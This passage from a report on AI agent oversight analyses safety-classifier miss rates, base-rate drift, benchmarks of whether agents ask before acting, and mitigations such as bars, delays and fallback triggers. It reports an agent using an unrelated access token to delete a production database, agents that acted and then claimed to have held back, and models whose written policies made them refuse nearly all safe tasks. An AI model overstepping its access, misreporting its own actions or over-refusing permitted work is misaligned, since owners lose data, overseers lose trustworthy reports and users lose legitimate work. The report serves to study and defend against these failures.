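Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and see no contradiction. The classifier's sensitivity, like a medical test's, is an average over different kinds of positive case, and the ambiguous tasks are almost all of one difficult kind. Anthropic had found the same weakness in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who asks for a tidier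 code change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

Suppose the classifier misses 5% of blatantly harmful actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. It then misses 17% of all harmful actions if 18% of them are ambiguous, and 28% if that share doubles to 36%. Vaguer requests also lead agents to propose more unwanted actions, so the base rate and the miss rate can rise together.

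Other tests of Claude Code's classifier fit this explanation.

| Harmful actions in the test | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% of 1,000 | Anthropic |
| Simulated attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% | Anthropic |
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in approval requests | 11% of 1,053 | Anthropic |
| Real overeager actions | 17% of 52 | Anthropic |
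| Actions outside the permitted scope, November 2026 | 54% of 24 | Yang and colleagues |
| Ambiguous tasks, April 2026, checked actions only | 70% of 91 | Ji and colleagues |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the differences between their results are not all due to the test cases. The 7% miss rate dates from after Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate on real traffic.

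A check can also have almost nothing to catch in a test. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check on. But even with the check off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 2.4% of those using the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those using manual approval. The lower rate is encouraging, but users who chose the classifier may have given their agents different work, with a different base rate of harmful actions.

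### When the user states the limits

Yang and colleagues reused the 128 ambiguous requests to find out why checks miss so many out-of-scope actions. In their runs, 132 of 143 such actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of the agent's tools, so a check could hardly enforce the rule without getting it from another source.

The researchers then resubmitted the same actions with the rules added to the requests. The miss rates of the three products' checks fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false positive rates fell to 2% or 3%. Claude Code's check had blocked a slightly larger share of harmless actions than of harmful ones. With the rules stated, it blocked harmful actions at about 48 times the rate of harmless ones, though this likelihood ratio is estimated from only 76 actions.

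Using a stronger model did not remove the need for stated limits. Running Claude Code's check on Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the usual model reduced misses from 10 to 1 of 24 actions, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. The usual model was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds of testing.

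Stating the limits also changed the agents' behaviour. In 384 new runs with the rules in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or about eight incidents a week for a company that runs a thousand such tasks weekly. The researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, which made them complete and correct, but few busy users will write rules that carefully.

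### Whether agents ask before acting

An agent that asks its user before doing anything doubtful leaves fewer errors for a check to catch. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models do this, using 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs designed to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleaned up, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

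Every model acted less often when the action was irreversible, with drops ranging from 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs that varied stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

In these scenarios, the models only judged actions that someone else had proposed. When Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, every model asked for permission less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear, because the tasks also required the model to devise the action itself and did not mention permission. Still, a company that relied on the judgment test could greatly overestimate how often this model would refer such decisions to a person.

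Agreement with human judgments can also mislead. Pochampally's simple keyword rule agreed with the majority of three annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it mostly ignored the features that should matter. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models tested scored between 97.3% and 100%.

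Agents seem to take little account of how much damage a mistake could do. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on 69 kinds of operations task, each worded in 32 ways. The agents changed the wrong thing or changed too much in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. They chose the wrong target much more often when the request was unclear about which target was meant. Saying that the same operation was on a shared production system made them only slightly less likely to act.

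Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found a similar lack of extra caution. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act on one task in each pair and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. Agents score only if they get both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

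Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They held back correctly in 58.5% of cases when the task would have changed something and in 61.8% when it only called for a report. Option value would favour more caution in tasks that would change something, since a report changes nothing.

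Some failures in this benchmark do no harm. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no critical action but never explained why. In the worst failures, 115 runs (2.6%), the agent went ahead and then claimed to have held back. On one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An operator who counted refusals from the agents' messages alone would record many of these runs as successes.

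Half of the benchmark's tasks call for restraint, surely far more than in ordinary use, so it does not measure the base rate in operation. Its results suggest that a new model can raise or lower that rate. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

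### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found a mismatch in credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command deleted the production database and its backups within nine seconds.

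The agent was supposed to work in staging, where a mistaken deletion does little harm, but the token it used also worked on production. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's description of the incident, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but its setup process did not make the choice obvious.

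Whether the deletion could be undone also depended on how it was made. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but a deletion made through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

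In this incident, the harm a mistake could do clearly changed. An agent can make the same wrong guess equally often in staging and in production, so a good record in staging would not show how much harm the guess can do in production. This one incident is not evidence that a base rate had also changed, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended harmlessly.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to its action. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against irreversible commands in git, a version-control tool, unless the user explicitly requests them. Applied literally, that rule does not cover storage volumes. Yang and colleagues tested only complete rules, so their results do not show how well agents or checks handle a rule with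 a gap like this one.

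## What an AI agent should do when the base rate drifts

An operator who suspects that the base rate has changed can keep the tested threshold, recalibrate continuously, use one threshold for a whole range of base rates, suspend irreversible actions, or bar some actions from the start. One example for comparing these policies is an agent that permanently deletes fake accounts from a website. Its scores follow the two bell curves from earlier, and deleting a genuine account is ten times as bad as missing a fake one. The operator set the threshold at 3.0, the best value when 10% of accounts are fake. The table gives the total harm per 10,000 accounts, counting each missed fake as 1.

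| Policy | Threshold | 10% fake | 1% fake | 30% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tested threshold | 3.0 | 622 | 184 | 1,590 |
| Recalibrate to the true rate | 3.0, 3.8 or 2.55 | 622 | 86 | 1,360 |
| Recalibrate to an estimate of 3% | 3.43 | 692 | 97 | 2,020 |
| Leave the threshold at 3.8 | 3.8 | 795 | 86 | 2,370 |
| One threshold for 1% to 10% | 3.25 | 651 | 117 | 1,840 |
| One threshold for 1% to 30% | 2.9 | 628 | 231 | 1,510 |
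| Delete above 3.8, review from 2.55 to 3.8 | two | 435 | 60 | 1,270 |
| Never delete | none | 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 |

Excess caution does little harm when fake accounts are rare but a lot when they are common. Never deleting accounts produces a loss only 14 higher than the best threshold does at a 1% rate, but 1,640 higher at 30%. If an operator raises the threshold to 3.8 during a quiet period and forgets to lower it, the loss is about 1,010 higher than necessary when the rate reaches 30%. An operator who raises the threshold therefore also needs a plan for lowering it.

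### Keeping the tested threshold

The case for leaving the threshold alone is that the operator has tested it and small drifts barely matter. If the share of fake accounts halves to 5% or doubles to 20%, the expected loss with a threshold of 3.0 is only about 7% higher than with the best threshold for the new rate.

*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) argues that a change in the data calls for a new decision only if some alternative has become better than the current choice. In one of its simulated shifts, the losses from every option rise by the same proportion, so the current choice is still the best. In another, the current choice's losses stay the same, but a competing option's losses fall below them. An operator who watched only the current choice's losses would react to the first shift and miss the second.

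Losses are even more misleading for the account-deleting agent, because they shrink as fake accounts become rarer. But when fewer than about 2.6% of accounts are fake, the tested threshold is worse than never deleting anything. Keeping that threshold is reasonable only while the operator has evidence that the rate is still fairly close to 10%.

### Recalibrating continuously

Even a rough correction helps. If the operator estimates 3% when the true rate is 1%, the cost falls from 184 to 97, which is most of the possible gain. But the correction has to be in the right direction. An operator who wrongly concludes that the rate has risen to 30% lowers the threshold to 2.55, which raises the cost to 566 when the true rate is 1%.

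Continuous recalibration also faces the selective labels problem, since nobody may ever find out whether a deleted account was genuine. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in models whose decisions also change the data they later receive. It proposes assuming a range for the unknown labels and training on the worst loss within that range. Repeated retraining then ends up within a bounded distance of the stable model that full labels would give. This is a sensible safeguard, but the operator has to know the range, which is harder when the base rate drifts.

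### One threshold for a range of base rates

Choosing a threshold for a range of base rates requires only the limits of that range, not an estimate of the current rate. The choice is still equivalent to assuming a single rate, though. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) restates the classical result that the rule with the smallest worst-case loss is the best rule for the least favourable base rate. The compromise thresholds in the table minimise the largest regret instead, but each is also the best threshold for a particular rate (3.25 for 5% and 2.9 for 13%).

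Widening the range of base rates from 1–10% to 1–30% makes the agent less cautious, because the total loss from mistakes is much larger at 30%. At a 1% rate, the compromise for the wider range has a loss of 231, more than twice the loss from never deleting.

Some guarantees hold over a wide range of base rates. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) tested eleven language models on accept-or-reject decisions, with fixed thresholds and a target of at most 5% disagreement among the decisions they certified. As the share of cases to reject rose from 5% to 50%, thresholds set for the average case exceeded the target for at least one model at every step, reaching 9.5% at worst. Thresholds that controlled disagreement separately for accept and reject cases kept it below 4% for every model. If the error rate is below 5% in both classes, it is below 5% in any mixture of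 them, provided that the kinds of cases within each class haven't changed.

That guarantee doesn't cover the share of actions that are mistaken. An agent that catches 96% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 4% of genuine ones meets a 5% error target at any base rate. But when only 1% of accounts are fake, about four in five of its deletions are wrong.

A known range is better used to find the cases whose treatment depends on where in that range the base rate falls. Flores and colleagues observe that if an operator can bound the base rate, the model's probabilities need to be accurate only in the corresponding band. If the range is 1% to 30%, the account-deleting agent is never justified in deleting an account that scores below 2.55 and always justified in deleting one that scores above 3.8, so only the accounts in between need review. If each review costs 0.1, and reviewers miss 10% of fake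 accounts and wrongly flag 1% of genuine ones, this policy beats the best single threshold at all three rates in the table. It requires 99 reviews per 10,000 accounts at a 1% rate, 510 at 10% and 1,420 at 30%, so it fails if the team can handle only the number of reviews needed in quiet periods.

### Suspending irreversible actions

The operator may not know whether a drift alarm is false. Stopping deletions and dropping the pending cases saves 84 per 10,000 accounts if the rate has fallen to 1%, but loses 378 if it is still 10%. Suspension is therefore worthwhile only if the operator is at least 82% sure that the rate has fallen to 1%.

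Holding flagged accounts is much better than dropping them. If the agent keeps them in a queue until the operator has found the correct threshold, and the delay adds a loss of 0.1 per account, a true alarm reduces the total loss by 92 and a false one increases it by 51. A 36% chance that the base rate has fallen is then enough to justify holding the accounts.

The best response also depends on whether the rate has risen or fallen. If it has risen to 30%, never deleting leads to a loss of 3,000, compared with 1,590 for the old threshold. A rule that suspends deletions after any sign of drift would therefore do the most damage when fake accounts are most common.

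Suspension often means handing cases to people, and Mou and colleagues point out that people's accuracy can drift too. A sudden backlog may lower reviewers' accuracy just when the operator most needs good reviews.

### Barring some actions outright

Barring an agent from irreversible actions doesn't require an estimate of the base rate. How far a task can be rolled back depends on its tools, and Zhai and colleagues point out that this is known before the agent starts. Lin and colleagues describe withholding whole classes of irreversible operations by risk tier. They suggest that a coarse but reliable tier may limit the worst harm when finer confidence estimates are wrong.

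In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) distinguishes statistical abstention, where a system produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it, from structural abstention, where the system has no way to express a request it should not carry out. Wu's system answered business questions from a database. A language model could help interpret a question, but once the user had confirmed it, fixed code produced the number. For agents, Wu's rule is that a component that can fabricate may influence which action someone proposes, but never which action the system executes.

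Companies already use such bans. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid Claude Code to run recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it, and that a manager at Garner Health set it not to approve messages to other people. The vendor chose these examples, so they show that bans are practical but not how much harm they prevent.

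Barring a type of action also stops useful work that depends on it. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of an older Claude model working. A rule covering only high-severity actions would have paused 9 of the 29 actions that served an attack and left 312 of 770 successful harmless runs uninterrupted. A broader rule, which also covered sending data out after the agent had read any, would have paused all 29 but left only 119 harmless runs uninterrupted. If these rules had barred the actions instead of requiring approval, most of the harmless runs would have lost at least one step.

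A bar must also cover every route to the same effect, including file edits like those that went unchecked in the test by Ji, Li and colleagues. Bars therefore work best for a short list of catastrophic effects, enforced by the system that holds the data. The opposite error is to treat a dangerous setting like an ordinary one. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* about companies using safeguards designed for low-risk settings in hospitals or critical infrastructure.

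### Asking before the first irreversible step

Most tasks that end in an irreversible action begin with reversible ones, so the agent can choose when to ask for help. Lin and colleagues call this choice an optimal-stopping problem. If the agent waits, it may learn whether it needs help, but it may also take an irreversible action first.

Suppose an agent copies customer records to a new system, deletes the originals and then emails the customers, with a 10% chance that it has selected the wrong customers. Let the loss be 100 for a wrong deletion, 5 for a wrong email and 1 for asking. Asking just before the deletion prevents an expected loss of 10.5, while asking just after it prevents only 0.5, which is less than the loss from asking. Asking at the start would also prevent the wrong deletion, but it might be unnecessary because the agent could settle the doubt itself by reading the records.

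People take time to answer, which is a reason to ask somewhat earlier. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows that an agent missing some information should search for it until a certain number of searches have failed, and then ask. If asking has little downside, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. An agent considering a deletion could likewise ask and continue all its reversible work, as long as it doesn't delete anything before the answer arrives.

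*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral within tasks, to a larger model instead of a person. A small model played grid-world games in which one wrong step, such as walking onto lava, can end the attempt. It succeeded 85.5% of the time alone and 95% when it passed its most uncertain decisions to GPT-5.2. Passing on random decisions gave 93%, so most of the gain came from having the larger model make some of the decisions, and the evidence that choosing the most uncertain ones helped is weak.

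Deferring to a larger model can also make the deferral threshold out of date. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on games that the small model had played alone. Once the larger model took over some moves, the small model faced different positions and its uncertainty scores changed. The effect was small in their tests, and they suggest calibrating the threshold with deferral switched on.

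### Informed abstention

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that agents have a "compliance bias" because training, benchmarks and product metrics reward finishing the task. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. They cite a finding that graders of web agents score abstaining no higher than leaking a user's credit card details, since both earn zero.

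They propose that an agent should pause whenever the next action lacks something it requires:

- If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for that detail.
- If the agent cannot confirm the current state of the system, it makes one limited check and then hands over to a person if the doubt remains.
- If nobody has explicitly approved a binding or high-impact action, the agent describes the consequences and asks for approval.

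These conditions don't depend on the agent's confidence or on the base rate. If a request to give Sarah a bonus doesn't say which Sarah, the agent has a reason to ask which one, regardless of whether such requests go wrong one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones that supplied the detail or approval missing from the hazardous ones. They compared models with no abstention policy, models with the policy in their instructions, and models with a separate program that checked each action before it ran. For three of the seven models, the next table shows the share of hazardous actions stopped, followed by the share of safe tasks completed.

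| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 53%, 79% | 51%, 92% | 62%, 29% |
| Policy in the instructions | 83%, 4% | 63%, 83% | 76%, 8% |
| Separate check | 90%, 92% | 88%, 75% | 90%, 79% |

Written instructions made two of these models refuse nearly everything, even with explicit approval. The separate check did much better, which is good evidence for enforcing a pause outside the model.

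Over-blocking is still a serious objection. With the separate check, GPT-4o failed to complete 2 of the 24 safe tasks. If the check wrongly stopped 8% of safe actions in deployment and one action in 1,000 were hazardous, only about 1% of its stops would be justified. The rate for routine actions is probably lower, because the safe scenarios closely resembled the hazardous ones, but 24 scenarios are too few to confirm this. The check for approval also relies on a language model to judge a conversation, so it will sometimes be wrong, unlike a check for an empty field.

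### Reversible substitutes

An operator can also make the action less final. The agent can move a file to the trash, release a change to a few users first, or schedule a deletion that people can cancel.

Suppose the website waits a week before each deletion, and owners of genuine accounts cancel nine in ten of the mistaken ones. The average harm of a false positive falls from 10 to 1. At a 1% rate, the old threshold of 3.0 then costs 63 instead of 184, and it is almost exactly the best threshold. The delay has nearly cancelled out an elevenfold fall in the prior odds without anyone having to notice the fall. (This ignores the harm that fake accounts do during the week.)

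Staged release limits the damage and lets the operator measure the error rate. If the agent deletes 40 flagged accounts and waits for complaints, the operator should expect about one mistaken deletion at the old base rate of 10%, and about eight if the base rate has fallen to 1%. This measurement works only if the account owners notice the deletions and can still complain.

Few systems support undoing an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes mechanisms that only correct the agent's own memory, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments are rarer. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that attempt recovery. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions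 that a separate undo agent can reverse.

An undo that works in a simple test can fail in use. Waghmare and Sufi found that undoing a commit in the version-control tool Git normally restored everything they measured, but lost the record of an unfinished merge. In a database test, the change became permanent before the tool reported back, so a later rollback command did nothing. When someone else had since edited the same file, a merge procedure removed the agent's change and kept the other person's work if the edits were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the procedure left the file for a person to resolve.

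*Task-State Governance* (2026) warns of a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility" and proposes a rollback screen that marks the effects a rollback cannot undo. Before lowering a threshold because an undo exists, an operator should check that the undo covers the route the agent uses. In the PocketOS deletion, the host's undo did not cover the route the agent used.

### Fallback triggers

A fallback trigger switches an agent to a more cautious mode after a predefined sign of trouble. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the session if nobody is there to ask. Anthropic describes this return to manual approval as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

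At the measured false positive rate of 0.4%, three harmless actions in a row would almost never all be blocked by chance, so reaching the limit of three consecutive blocks suggests either a persistent agent or an unusual kind of task. The limit of twenty total blocks takes much longer to reach. If one action in 100 is harmful and the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, the twentieth block comes after about 1,600 actions, and about three harmful actions have already got through.

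Ending a session is not always safe either, for example if the agent has deleted the old records but not finished writing the new ones. A good fallback would first block new irreversible actions and let the agent finish or undo its reversible ones. Since users approve nearly every prompt, the approval screen should also clearly show that the trigger has fired.

### Changes an agent may not notice

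Several of these policies rely on the agent recognising when it needs help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without further assumptions, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often and still approach the mentor's performance.

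*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do their task well in a world where some states are impossible to leave. The guaranteed bound on an agent's average shortfall shrinks slowly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the bound after *T* steps is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps, though an agent may do better than the bound.

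Both proofs assume the agent can tell when a situation differs from those it has seen. Checking for such differences is a reasonable way to catch a new kind of file or an unfamiliar system, but not a change in the base rate. Fake and genuine accounts each look as they did before, so an agent that asks only about unfamiliar accounts will not ask more often.

A single session may also contain too few cases to reveal the change. At a 10% base rate, an agent reviewing 50 accounts should flag two or three on average, but about 7% of the time it will flag none. An operator who pools 1,000 such sessions would see the change clearly, with about 320 flags instead of the usual 2,560. The operator should monitor the base rate across sessions and send the agents a new threshold when it changes, instead of expecting each agent to work it out.

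### Many copies with one threshold

If 1,000 copies of the agent each check 100 accounts an hour using a stale threshold of 3.0, together they delete about 134 genuine accounts an hour at a 1% base rate, or about 3,200 a day. If a hundred websites each set their own threshold, and each has a 10% chance of getting it badly wrong, about ten would be wrong at any time. If they all share one threshold with the same chance of error, there is a 10% chance that all hundred are wrong together. The expected number of websites with a bad threshold is ten in both cases, but a support team that could restore the accounts of ten websites may be unable to help a hundred.

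Shared settings are now common. For example, parts of the instructions for Claude Code's classifier are the same for everyone, although companies can add their own trusted systems, block rules and exceptions. A flaw in the shared part affects every user at once, but the developer can pool evidence from all of them and correct it in one update. Releasing a new threshold to a few sites first keeps most of this advantage and limits the damage if the correction is wrong.

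Asking a second copy of the agent to approve each deletion adds little protection. Five independent checkers that each err 10% of the time would all be wrong about once in 100,000 cases, but five copies with the same weakness could all be wrong once in ten. Lin and colleagues cite work on medical questions in which specialist models erred more independently than clones of one general model. Even specialists will agree on the wrong answer if they all start from the same outdated base rate.

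A cap on deletions per hour would catch a fault that makes the agents flag far too many accounts, but it would miss a fall in the base rate. When the base rate drops from 10% to 1%, deletions across the 1,000 copies fall from about 5,100 an hour to 630, while mistaken deletions rise slightly. The operator therefore also needs an alarm for unusually few deletions, alongside a random sample held back for checking.
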